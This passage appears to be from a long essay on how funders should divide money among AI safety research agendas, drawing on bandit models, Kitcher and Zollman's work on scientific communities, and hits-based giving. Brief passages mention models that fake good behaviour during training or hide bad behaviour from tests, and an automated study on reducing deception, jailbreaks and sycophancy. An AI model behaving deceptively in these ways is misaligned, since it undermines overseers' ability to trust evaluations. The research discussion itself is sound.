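A protein laboratory learns fairly soon whether a trial has worked, but a safety funder may wait two years for a paper and then learn only whether the method did well on a test. This proxy is much less informative than the result the funder cares about. Suppose the proxy in the two-grant example correctly indicates success or failure 70 percent of the time. A good test result then raises the new agenda's estimated chance of success from 0.50 to only 0.567. Trying the new agenda first yields 1.058 successes on average, less than the 1.10 from the known agenda. The proxy would have to be right 95 percent of the time for exploration to break even.

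A longer horizon partly offsets this weakness. With ten grants left, even one trial followed by a permanent choice based on the 70 percent proxy yields 5.525 on average, slightly more than the 5.50 from the known agenda. But more grants cannot correct a proxy that is wrong in the same direction every time. If a test rewards models for hiding bad behaviour, the funder will become more and more confident in the wrong agenda.

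The prospects of a safety agenda also change while nobody funds it. A new kind of AI model can make a neglected method practical or a popular one obsolete. Mathematicians call a problem whose options change even when nobody chooses them a restless bandit, and index rules are generally not optimal for it. Old evidence loses value as agendas change, so a funder should sometimes return to one that failed years ago. The protein laboratories instead favoured recent projects, which may have been reasonable if the people who knew the older ones had left.

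Another difference is that researchers need time to learn new methods, so switching agendas reduces their output. In the two-grant example, exploring is no longer worthwhile if returning to the known agenda loses more than about 0.017 of a success. With ten grants left, it is worthwhile even if returning loses half a success. People who can move easily between agendas should therefore do more of the exploring, especially when few grants remain.

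New agendas also keep appearing, and UCB1 requires a funder to try every agenda once before giving any a second grant. With about 70 agendas, the funder would first have to make about 70 grants regardless of promise, and might never finish if researchers proposed new agendas faster than the funder could make grants. In the protein programme, a separate process, which Zhuo did not model, selected which proteins the laboratories could try. A safety funder also has to select which agendas to consider, and this may matter as much as the rule for dividing money among them.

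The standard model also treats agendas as independent, but one result can bear on several. If an experiment showed that models learn early in training to fake good behaviour, it would count against all three cheap training techniques that Dung and Mai found to share this weakness. Such an experiment is worth more than its own agenda's chance of success suggests. The protein laboratories benefited similarly, because a failure on one protein improved their predictions for others with similar properties. In a field with many researchers, however, shared bad news can lead everyone to abandon a good agenda too early.

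The most serious difference from the bandit model is that the outcome that matters may come only once. A gambler collects winnings throughout the evening, whereas safety researchers may need one method to work on one dangerous system. Best-arm identification fits this better than rules that maximize total successes along the way. But it still assumes that trial results are a fair guide to the final result, and a method that works on today's models may not work on a much more capable system.

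The exact indices and percentages therefore do not transfer to AI safety. The argument for exploring early rather than late is more robust, because it requires only that the funder can change course and has some time left to use the result. The same is true of the argument for giving an agenda with few results more benefit of the doubt than one with many failures. A funder can also make learning easier by running more trials at once, shortening the wait for results or paying for more accurate tests. In the example with the 70 percent proxy, a better test would be more useful than a second untried agenda.

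### How timelines change the answer

In AI safety, the horizon depends mainly on when dangerous systems will arrive, and informed people in 2026 disagree about this by decades. Suppose two funders each make one round of grants a year, starting in 2027. One expects AI systems to take over most AI research by the end of 2028, so it has two rounds left. The other expects human-level AI around 2050, so it has 24.

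If results arrive within a year, the first funder gains less than 1 percent by funding the untried agenda first. If they take two years, the first funder cannot use them and should choose the known agenda. The second funder gains more than 11 percent from exploring, which is the gain with ten grants left. Short timelines therefore favour exploitation, as in Cotra's argument for black box evaluations.

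Most funders are unsure which of these views is right, and even a small chance of a long horizon can justify exploring. Suppose a funder will make either one more grant or ten, and will learn which only after making the first. Trying the new agenda lowers the expected number of successes by 0.05 if there is one grant and raises it by 0.59 if there are ten. The funder should therefore explore unless the chance of having only one grant is above about 92 percent.

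That threshold falls if success matters more in the short scenario, as it does under logarithmic returns. If success in the short scenario counts ten times as much, the funder should explore only if the chance of that scenario is below about 54 percent. A funder who cannot assign probabilities to these dates may prefer to limit regret, which is how much worse their choice does than the best choice for the scenario that occurs.

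The value of exploring depends more on the number of decisions left than on the number of years left. A funder who expects dangerous systems in 2028 has time for only one or two slow theoretical projects but dozens of week-long experiments. Short timelines therefore count more against slow exploration than against exploration in general.

### Cheaper exploration through automated research

Automated research could make quick experiments much cheaper, which could make exploration worthwhile even when a funder has only one grant left. Suppose the funder can first run a small trial of the new agenda that is as informative as a full grant. The trial is worth running if it costs less than about 10 percent of the grant. If the trial is right only 70 percent of the time, it has to cost less than about 1.5 percent.

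One recent system builds the shrinking horizon into its own choices. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, describe AI agents that plan and run research under a fixed budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. One agent proposes research plans and another carries them out. The system stores the plans as a branching tree, with an average score for each branch, and chooses among tested branches with probabilities proportional to:

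(average score)^α, where α = 1/(share of the budget left), up to a maximum of 10

Suppose two branches have average scores of 0.6 and 0.4. At the start, α is 1 and the better branch has a 60 percent chance of getting the next attempt. That chance rises to 69 percent when half the budget is left and to 98 percent when a tenth is left. The scores don't change, so the shift from exploration to exploitation comes only from the shrinking budget.

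Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with AutoResearch, a simpler system in which one agent keeps revising its current approach. Both had the same token budget. On 12 tasks that involved rediscovering known findings in AI research, PrimeScientist's average score was 10.3 percent higher, and it made 50.6 percent fewer research attempts. Excluding one task reduced the score advantage to about 4 percent.

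Those results came from a single run of each system per task. When Yu and colleagues ran each system three times on six programming tasks with a smaller model, the average scores were almost identical, at 0.4363 and 0.4359, though PrimeScientist still made about 24 percent fewer attempts. Making fewer attempts saves time when each one requires a long experiment, but it does not necessarily reduce token use, because PrimeScientist also uses tokens for planning.

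A separate test isolated the effect of adapting to the budget. Across six tasks, the adaptive rule averaged 0.537, against 0.507 for a rule that always concentrated heavily on the best branch and 0.502 for random choice. The adaptive rule was best on only three of the six tasks, and the averages come from two or three runs per task. These results modestly support the theory's main prediction, that a researcher should explore widely at first and narrow down as resources run out.

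Automated systems have also begun to work on alignment itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study linked to Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a language model, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve the model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once without making it much less capable.

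The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark that the agents had not used, to audits over longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents from human researchers' ideas did not improve the results, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that such agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. If that holds more widely, automation could ease the shortage of senior people that now limits how many agendas the field can try.

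However, these agents worked on failures that public benchmarks can already measure, and PrimeScientist's tasks also came with a score, but there is no such measure for hidden goals. Cheap automated trials may therefore lead funders to favour agendas that are easy to test, even if those agendas matter less. A funder could counter this by leaving more of the measurable work to automated systems and moving experienced researchers to problems that lack good tests, including the problem of developing those tests.

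## How shared information can end exploration too early

The bandit model has one funder who makes every decision, but in a research field hundreds of people choose their own work and learn from one another's results. According to *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, results, grants and prestige lead scientists to spread out over different approaches without anyone planning it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher called this the division of cognitive labour.

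Exploration can break down because people can learn from what others try. Suppose two researchers each have two grants left and can see each other's results. As before, a known agenda succeeds 55 percent of the time and a second agenda is untried. A researcher who tries the new agenda first expects 1.108 successes. The other can use their first grant on the known agenda and switch only if the trial succeeds, which gives 1.158. Each therefore prefers to let the other explore. If both wait, neither learns about the new agenda and each expects 1.10 successes.

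### Why everyone may choose the same approach

Even researchers who care only about the truth may all work on the same theory. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists in 1787 choosing between Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. An experiment shifts the evidence from 51–49 for the old theory to 51–49 against it. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, the whole field switches at once, though the two theories are still almost equally likely to be true.

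Kitcher thought a research community could benefit from a minority working on a theory even when the evidence leaned against it. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and Kitcher argued that geology was better off because they did.

His mathematical example is a group of chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. If n people use a method, its chance of success is:

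p(1 − e^(−kn))

p is a method's chance of success with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly the chance approaches p as people are added. Suppose there are 100 chemists, p is 0.6 for the better method and 0.3 for the other, and k is 0.05 for both. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the chance that one of them succeeds is the sum of their chances.

| How the chemists choose | On the better method | On the other method | Chance of success |
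|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the better method | 100 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Each maximises their own chance of a prize | 72 | 28 | 0.81 |
| Best division for the community | 57 | 43 | 0.83 |

### How competition for credit can spread people out

The middle row shows Kitcher's main result. He assumed that if a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning the prize. When all 100 chemists use the better method, each has a 0.6 percent chance of winning. The first to switch to the worse method would have a 1.5 percent chance. Chemists keep switching until nobody gains by moving, and the resulting division between the methods is close to the best one, even though each chemist acts selfishly.

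This works less well if an approach needs a critical mass of people. Suppose each method's chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as people join, and it takes 20 people to reach the full chance. If everyone is on the better method, a chemist who leaves alone has only a 0.2 percent chance of the prize, so nobody leaves. Kitcher's solution is for a laboratory director to switch and bring their students along. In a laboratory of five, each member's chance would rise to about 0.9 percent.

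In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens used similar reasoning to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. This priority rule suits problems where a second success adds little. It attracts people to promising approaches but discourages them from joining crowded ones, where someone else will probably succeed first.

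*Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"*, a LessWrong post, raises the objection that truth-seekers would not need such incentives, because with the evidence at 51–49 they would suspend judgement and explore both theories. This objection is good for near ties but weaker when one theory looks much better, as in du Toit's case. A chemist commented that supporters of rival theories often run the same experiments, in which case crowding into one theory does little harm. The post's author replied that geologists who blame volcanoes for the death of the dinosaurs dig at different sites from those who blame a meteor.

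Competition for credit also has drawbacks. A researcher quoted in ASU News' *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021) warns that the need to come first tempts people to cut corners. Some publishers, including PLOS and eLife, now accept findings identical to recently published ones, which reduces the pressure to publish first. Strevens's *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) examines how the priority rule might fail to send scientists to the right projects.

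AI safety does not fit Kitcher's conditions well. He assumed that everyone can recognise a correct answer, but nobody can yet confirm that a method would control a very capable system. Until someone can, researchers' credit depends on what reviewers, employers and funders think of their work. If those people favour the popular agenda, researchers seeking credit will crowd into it further. The Conversation's *Scientists falter as much as bankers in pursuit of answers* describes a computer model in which peer reviewers learn from a manuscript which hypothesis its author favours, then decide which one to favour in their own next paper. Herding can start this way without new evidence.

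### Zollman's model

Bad luck can also end exploration, even if nobody cares about credit. Zollman (2007) used a model from economics to ask whether scientists do better when they see all of one another's results. It has four steps:

1. A network links the scientists. On a ring, each person exchanges results with two neighbours. In a complete network, everyone exchanges results with everyone else.
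2. Everyone knows that option A succeeds 50 percent of the time. Option B actually succeeds 50.1 percent of the time, but the scientists know only that its rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 percent.
3. Each scientist starts with a random belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better. Those above 0.5 try B 1,000 times, and the others try A 1,000 times.
4. The scientists update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of their neighbours, and choose again.

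Only trials of B reveal anything new. If everyone moves to A, research on B ends for good, even though B is better.

Larger differences make the arithmetic easier to follow, so suppose B succeeds either 60 or 40 percent of the time, and the true rate is 60 percent. Each success then multiplies a scientist's odds that B is better by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Three of six scientists favour B and try it ten times each. They get only 13 successes in 30 trials, and the chance of 13 or fewer is about 5 percent. Anyone who saw all 30 results would divide their odds that B is better by about 5.

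| Starting belief that B is better | Successes in ten trials | New belief if everyone shares results | New belief from own results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

In a complete network, all three scientists who favour B drop below 0.5 and switch to A. The other three already preferred A and have seen the same bad results, so nobody tries B again. If the six are instead arranged in a ring, with no two of the scientists who favour B next to each other, none of those three sees another's trials of B. The third scientist therefore keeps testing B and may later persuade the others.

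Zollman found that the ring was more likely than the complete network to settle on the better option, but took longer. When he compared every possible network of six people, networks with more links were less reliable on average.

A later version, by Zollman (2009), made both options uncertain and varied how strongly people held their first beliefs. Each first belief works like a record of imaginary past successes and failures. Someone who starts with two of each and then sees eight successes in 12 trials raises their estimated success rate from 0.50 to 0.63, while someone who starts with 50 of each raises it only to 0.52.

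With weak starting beliefs, the ring again did best and the complete network worst. As Zollman made the scientists more stubborn, the gap closed. Once the imaginary records numbered in the thousands, the complete network did best, because its members saw enough evidence to eventually change their minds. On the ring, stubborn scientists saw so little evidence that many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Either limited information or strong beliefs can therefore protect a good option from early bad luck, but the two together can stop a community from ever agreeing. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, which lasts long enough to test each option properly and then ends.

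### The peptic ulcer case

Zollman's historical example is research on peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. From the late nineteenth century, some researchers suspected bacteria and others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in the stomach after examining samples from more than 1,000 people, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. In Zollman's account, the study led nearly everyone to work on acid, and serious research on bacteria stopped for more than 20 years.

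A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently successfully, but could not get his results published and was eventually fined. In 1979 Robin Warren saw the bacteria that cause ulcers in a human stomach. His colleague Barry Marshall later drank a solution of them, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

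Historical evidence casts doubt on this story, although it fits the model well. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) analysed English-language papers from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Earlier claims about particular bacteria had failed to replicate, while surgery to reduce stomach acid appeared to work. Many doctors also thought ulcers had several causes, including stress, so they were not choosing between two options as the scientists in Zollman's model do.

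If this is right, researchers still abandoned a good hypothesis too early, but not mainly because one study circulated widely. Radomski and colleagues add that other historical examples of harm from too much communication may be hard to find. The case for restricting communication therefore rests mostly on simulations.

### How narrow the result is

Those simulations give less support than they first seemed to. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O’Connor and Bruner, 2016) shows that the same model gives the ring a clear advantage only when the problem is very hard. With six scientists each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage shrinks to about 2 percentage points if B succeeds 51 percent of the time, and effectively disappears at 53 percent or more. The advantage also shrinks when each scientist gathers more data per round, because misleading results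 become rarer.

Larger communities gain little accuracy from having fewer links. With 100 scientists and B at 50.1 percent, the ring found the better option in 100 percent of runs and the complete network in 99.12 percent. But scientists in the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 in the complete network. Researchers who expect dangerous AI within a few years could not accept taking about 100 times as long to improve accuracy by less than one percentage point.

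Changing the model's structure can reverse the result. The complete network can do better than the ring if scientists sometimes test the option they think is worse. It also does better if some members care more about promoting their own view than about the truth.

Less communication helps only in a narrow range of cases, and nobody can check in advance whether AI safety is one of them. The field's few researchers and noisy results suggest that it might be, but the answer also depends on how much better one agenda is than another, which is what the research is supposed to find out. Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that good data is scarcest on hard problems, so hiding it is especially harmful there. They recommend gathering more data, adding researchers or having some people test options that look worse. They still accept Zollman's broader finding that temporary diversity helps, because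 it holds across many different models.

### Other ways to preserve diversity

Later simulations produced temporary diversity in several other ways, most of which would be bad policy.

| Source of diversity | Why approaches survive longer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Mild confirmation bias | People discount evidence against their own approach | Stronger bias creates camps that never agree |
| Distrust between groups | Bad luck in one group affects the other less | Too much distrust blocks good evidence as well |
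| Companies that keep results secret | Outsiders have less evidence, so they test for longer | The companies learn more than the outsiders, who may settle on the worse option |
| A dominant group that ignores outsiders | The dominant group has less evidence, so it tests for longer | It is unjust, and the dominant group may stay wrong |
| Funding for unpopular work | Some people keep testing approaches that look worse | Funders have to decide which unpopular work deserves support |

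Funding is the most practical of these ways to keep exploration going because it doesn't require anyone to reason badly or hide results. Funders can give most of their money to the leading approaches and reserve a smaller share for others. They can also give a few groups long grants to explore, so that other researchers don't have to keep changing fields. When reviewers disagree about which proposals are best, a funder can reject the clearly weak ones and choose among the rest by lottery.

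People who do unpopular work take a personal risk, because they are less likely to make a discovery and get credit for it. A funder who wants them to continue may have to offer more secure jobs or reward careful negative results.

### Copying a better approach instead of the best one

Another type of simulation suggests that people can preserve diversity without using a worse approach themselves. Each research approach is a string of 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to use a certain instrument, and its score depends on how well the choices work together. Many combinations are good, and making small changes to one of them may not lead to the best one.

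In each simulation, 100 agents try small changes to their own approach and keep those that help. Every few rounds, they also look at other agents' approaches. In one community, each agent copies the best approach it can see, while in another, each copies a randomly chosen approach that is better than its own.

The community whose agents copy the best approach leads at first and agrees sooner, but the other community usually ends with a higher score. To see why, suppose three approaches score 5, 6 and 7, and small changes could raise the 6 to 10 but the 7 only to 8. If everyone immediately copies the 7, the community gets stuck at 8. If some agents copy the 6, they may improve it to 10 before the next round of copying.

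Copying any better approach has the greatest advantage over copying the best one in closely connected communities, so it may let them keep communication open. The advantage is less reliable if agents copy one another every round, because they have no time to improve an approach before leaving it. In a mixed community, agents that copy the best approach do better early on and still benefit from what the others find, so each agent has a reason to leave exploration to others.

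The simulated agents also see each approach's true score, whereas AI safety researchers see test results that may be misleading, so they cannot always tell which approaches are better than their own. The advice is most useful where a method has a reliable measure of progress. A team could then adopt a colleague's improvement without joining the most popular agenda.

### Sharing results in a closely connected field

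AI safety researchers read the same forums, often work in the same offices and apply to many of the same funders. The models favor sharing results openly while keeping some independence in deciding what to do about them. They don't justify closing the forums or separating the offices, which would also remove the mentoring and criticism that small groups need.

Repeated opinions can do more harm than shared data. Suppose someone with no view on an agenda reads a post arguing that the agenda will fail, and such posts are right 70 percent of the time. The reader should then be 70 percent confident that the agenda will fail. If three colleagues express the same doubt and the reader treats them as independent sources, each right 70 percent of the time, the reader's confidence rises to 97 percent. But if all three got the doubt from the same post, the reader's confidence should stay at 70 percent.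 Researchers can reduce this error by saying whether a view comes from their own work or from something they read.

Working separately for a short time can also help people check one another. Four teams in the Event Horizon Telescope project each produced images of a black hole before comparing them, so that one team's mistake would not influence the others. Grant reviewers could record their own ratings before discussing a proposal, much as the experts in the Delphi study did.

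A large funder needs to be especially careful because its decisions affect many groups at once. If ten organisations working on an agenda depend on the same funder, one mistaken decision can end all ten projects, even if the researchers still believe in them. Having separate funders helps only if they judge independently. If they all consult the same few advisers, they may make the same mistake.

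Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI safety researchers are herding. The field's early concentration on reinforcement learning looks like herding, but researchers may have separately reached the same view from the same evidence. Telling which happened would require knowing when they changed agendas and whether they were responding to new results or to one another. The wide disagreement in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that beliefs about many agendas had not converged by early 2025. But such disagreement protects a neglected agenda only if someone who believes in it can get paid to work on it.

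## Hits-based giving and rare large successes

In hits-based giving, a funder expects many grants to achieve little but hopes that a few very large successes, or hits, will make up for the failures. This is an argument for funding work on ideas that most experts doubt.

Holden Karnofsky set out the doctrine of hits-based giving in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, a large US funder that he then led and that is now called Coefficient Giving. He compared two $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, and the other has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so he considered them equally good. He was willing to fund work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail if the possible benefit was large enough.

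This much follows from maximising expected value. Karnofsky also claimed, on empirical grounds, that a philanthropist's best opportunities are often risky. Governments have to justify their spending to a wide public and companies have to make a profit, so both tend to avoid ideas that are unproven or slow to produce results. Ideas with strong evidence and broad appeal usually have funding already.

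### What the doctrine tells a grant-maker

Karnofsky listed seven rules that he considered sound for many decisions but wrong for finding hits. He rejected any rule that would have discouraged the greatest past successes.

| Common rule | Why Karnofsky set it aside |
|---|---|
| Require strong evidence first | Ideas with strong evidence usually have other funders |
| Seek a high chance of success | A few large successes can pay for many failures |
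| Defer to experts and conventional wisdom | Changing expert opinion on an important subject could itself be a hit |
| Avoid controversy | Neglected causes often face hostile social norms or organised opponents |
| Justify every grant fully in writing | Staff would avoid good grants that are hard to explain |
| Put extreme weight on avoiding conflicts of interest and intellectual bubbles | Some of the best ideas may come from the funder's friends |
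| Avoid looking overconfident and underinformed | A good but unpopular idea often looks like a bad one to outsiders |

He still wanted to know what experts thought, and considered it a bad sign if none of them agreed with a grant.

He advised funders to look for important, neglected and tractable problems, and to consider how much good a project could do at best and how much damage at worst. He said a funder should study a field deeply or trust someone who has. He thought few people should make the decisions, since a compromise among many people is easy to defend but unlikely to be extraordinary. He also advised giving strong leaders money with few conditions, and hesitating when another funder seems a natural fit, because that funder may have declined for good reason.

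The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, is more cautious. It says the funder probably overestimates grants more often than it underestimates them, which can be a reason to choose a safer grant over a risky one with a higher estimated value. If the chance of success in Karnofsky's example is 1 percent rather than 10, the risky grant prevents 50 deaths on average, a tenth as many as the safe one. Coefficient Giving also won't fund a project unless it is sure what success would look like, and it aims for projects whose worst plausible outcome is acceptable.

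### How a few grants can hold most of the value

The doctrine depends on a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are rare but still common enough to make up much of the total. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. If every grant does at least m units of good, the chance that a grant does more than x units is:

(m/x)^α

A smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is 1.5, about one grant in 32 does more than ten times the minimum, and one in 1,000 does more than 100 times the minimum.

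The same formula shows how much of the total comes from the best grants. If q is the share of grants in the top group, the weakest grant in that group does mq^(−1/α) units of good. In a Pareto distribution, the average value above any threshold is the threshold multiplied by α/(α − 1), and the overall average is m multiplied by the same number. The average grant in the top group is therefore q^(−1/α) times as good as the average grant overall. Multiplying this by q gives the group's share of the total value:

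q^(1 − 1/α)

With α at 1.5, the top 1 percent of grants account for 0.01^(1/3), or about 22 percent, of the total.

| α | Value from the top 1% of grants | Value from the top 20% | Grants that do less good than the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 34% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 58% | 81% |
| 1.16 | 53% | 80% | 90% |

The last column shows why a successful hits-based funder may seem to have a poor record. With α at 1.16, nine grants in ten do less good than the average, and a handful of them will probably include none of the grants that do the most good. The formula works only when α is above 1. Otherwise, the average is infinite in theory, and no record of past grants could reveal it.

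Nobody has measured α for AI safety grants. The Pareto distribution also gives every grant some positive value, so it leaves out grants that fail completely or do harm. A simpler model assumes that each grant either produces a hit or achieves nothing. At the 2 percent chance used earlier for neglected ideas, 35 independent grants give an even chance of at least one hit, and 114 give a 90 percent chance. A funder who makes 50 grants has a 36 percent chance of no hits at all. To break even at this rate, the average hit has to be worth at least 50 times the cost of a grant.

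### Many small bets or a few large ones

Hits-based giving supports diversification only if nobody can tell in advance which proposals will be hits. Suppose a funder has $100 million and 100 proposals, of which two on average will be hits. A hit that receives $1 million is worth 100 units. Returns follow the square-root curve, so a hit that receives $10 million is worth about 316 units.

| What the funder knows | $1 million for each of 100 proposals | $10 million for each of ten proposals |
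|---|---|---|
| All the proposals look alike, with a 2% chance each | 200 | 63 |
| Ten proposals stand out, with a 15% chance each | 200 | 474 |

The funder should support all of the proposals if they look alike, but put nearly everything into ten of them if those ten stand out. The ten large grants are better as long as the chosen proposals have more than about a 6.3 percent chance of a hit, or roughly three times the average. A funder can therefore justify large bets without identifying hits reliably, but it does need to choose much better than chance.

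Karnofsky thought that hits were probably hard to predict, but that some risky projects were much more promising than others. His advice to rely on a few well-informed people makes sense only if those people can tell which projects are more promising. Coefficient Giving reports, without giving figures, that a grantee's past performance predicts later results, which would support larger grants to people with good records.

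A funder can also start with many small grants and increase the promising ones. Nintil, a blog on how to organise science, describes a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015) in which starting many projects and stopping the unpromising ones early produces the most breakthroughs. Nintil objects that the model treats the pool of projects as fixed. Researchers may propose slow, ambitious work only if they expect enough time to finish it, so a funder known for early cuts may never receive the best proposals.

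### Famous successes in philanthropy

Karnofsky's main evidence was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on farming in poor countries that led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving more than a billion lives. According to one history, Katharine McCormick alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors funded long-term efforts to change the American legal profession without being able to predict whether they would succeed. Coefficient Giving now also cites the March of Dimes, a charity that funded Jonas Salk's polio vaccine despite scientists' doubts.

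All of these cases come from lists of successes, so they cannot show how often such bets fail. Karnofsky acknowledged this but replied that he had not picked these funders from a huge number of possibilities, because each would probably have been on a short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the issue. Even so, those funders may have made many other grants that failed.

The size of the largest success is a better defence. If the Rockefeller Foundation deserves only 1 percent of the credit for saving a billion lives, and 10,000 similar grants achieved nothing, the average is still about 1,000 lives saved per grant. The case is therefore reasonable evidence that a rare hit can make up for many failures. It doesn't show that a funder today could find one, or that safety research offers hits of that size.

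Coefficient Giving also lists some of its own hits. From 2017 it funded David Baker's laboratory to apply machine learning to protein design, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It was also the first major funder of the American movement to relax limits on housebuilding, and it paid for campaigns that won cage-free commitments from more than 2,700 companies. The disappointments it lists include gene-drive research against malaria that has not yet saved lives, and advocacy for pandemic preparedness that failed to secure most of the proposed public money. Listing failures is useful, but the funder chose the examples itself and doesn't report what share of its grants became hits. Baker was already a leader in his field, so other funders might eventually have paid for the same work.

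### Funding that tolerates failure

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) provides better evidence because it has a comparison group. It compared American scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with others who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI chose people rather than projects. It usually appointed them for five years, reviewed them leniently the first time and let them drop ideas that didn't work. NIH funded defined projects, typically for three to five years, and was less forgiving at renewal.

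The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, along with 393 early-career prize winners who relied mostly on NIH funding. HHMI did not choose scientists at random, so Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists before HHMI appointed them. After excluding people without a good match, they compared how much output changed among the remaining 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners.

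An HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by an estimated 39 percent, and of papers among the most cited 1 percent by an estimated 96 percent. HHMI scientists also published an estimated 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had published before. We would expect this increase if they were taking more risks, and it is harder to explain if HHMI had simply chosen better scientists. HHMI scientists also moved further from their earlier topics.

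But the HHMI scientists were already ahead. Nintil calculates that, without statistical adjustment, before appointment they had 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1 percent as the prize winners, and by the end of the period studied they had 2.65 times as many. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that HHMI's judges may have been good at recognising people who were about to do something new. Nintil adds that the comparison covers a very small elite funded decades ago, so the benefits may shrink if a funder extends the same terms to many more people.

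Three details limit what an AI safety funder can conclude from the study. HHMI scientists did not publish more papers per dollar of funding, so some of the benefit may have come from extra money, which a funder with a fixed budget would have to take from other grantees. The groups' results began to diverge only four or five years after appointment, which is too late for a funder who expects dangerous AI in three years. HHMI also ended only 15.5 percent of appointments at the first review. The study is therefore much stronger evidence for being patient with proven researchers than for funding projects with a 90 percent chance of failure.

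Azoulay and colleagues also tell the story of Mario Capecchi, whom NIH reviewers advised in 1980 to drop a project on altering genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway and later shared a Nobel Prize. The reviewers were wrong about this project, but the story leaves out scientists who ignored similar advice and lost their funding.

### The comparison with venture capital

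Venture capitalists invest in young companies and expect most of their profit to come from a few. At an event held by Open Philanthropy (2017), Karnofsky imagined a philanthropist who makes ten big bets, nine of which fail badly, and still does well overall. If the bets are the same size and nine return nothing, the tenth has to return more than ten times its cost for the investor to profit.

Neither version of the doctrine gives figures for venture returns, so the comparison illustrates the idea but provides little evidence for it. Any such figures would need careful interpretation, because successful funds have more reason to publish their results than failed ones. Investors with a good reputation can also attract the best companies, so a fund's high returns may reflect that access more than its willingness to take risks.

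Azoulay and colleagues cite Tian and Wang (2010), who found that companies with more failure-tolerant venture investors later became more innovative. Those investors may also have chosen more innovative companies to begin with.

The comparison also breaks down because safety funders lack the clear measure of success that investors get when someone buys a company they backed. The possible losses differ too, since an investor usually can't lose more than the investment, but a grant that goes wrong can harm people who had no say in it.

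### Whether failures can count against the doctrine

Hits-based giving is hard to test because its supporters expect most grants to fail. Suppose supporters think each of a funder's grants has a 10 percent chance of being a hit, and critics think the chance is 1 percent. Ten failures in a row would have a 35 percent chance if the supporters are right and a 90 percent chance if the critics are. Someone who started with even odds should then favour the critics by only about 2.6 to 1. It would take 29 straight failures for the record to have less than a 5 percent chance under the supporters' estimate. In AI safety, people may also disagree about which grants were hits.

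Coefficient Giving's staff forecast each grant's chance of success and later check the forecasts, which partly answers this objection. A funder that makes 40 forecasts about whether grantees will hire a team or finish an experiment can soon learn whether its staff are overconfident. But grantees can meet all these goals without reducing any risk, so accurate forecasts don't show that the funder can find hits.

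Funders can also use hits-based giving to excuse weak reasoning. A funder who sets aside expert consensus, strong evidence and the need to persuade outsiders gives up three of the usual ways to catch a mistake. If only one in 50 ideas that experts dislike is excellent, their dislike is no reason to fund an idea. The funder needs other evidence to distinguish the excellent idea from the other 49.

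Open Philanthropy recognised this danger in 2016. Karnofsky wrote that hits-based funders differ from arrogant ones if they admit their uncertainty, study the case against their ideas and avoid deception or coercion. He also wanted staff to disclose personal connections, seek out opposing views and ask colleagues without those connections. These safeguards are sensible, but outsiders can check them only partly. If staff can't explain the full case for a grant in writing, a critic can't tell whether the unwritten part is deep knowledge or an opinion shared among friends.

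### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money (*OpenAI general support*, 2017). Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work.

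The funder thought OpenAI and DeepMind best combined leading research, top researchers and an explicit aim of building transformative AI. If such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that studied only the risks. The argument was also partly about option value, because the funder found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead and thought a close relationship with OpenAI would be useful in more situations than any single line of research.

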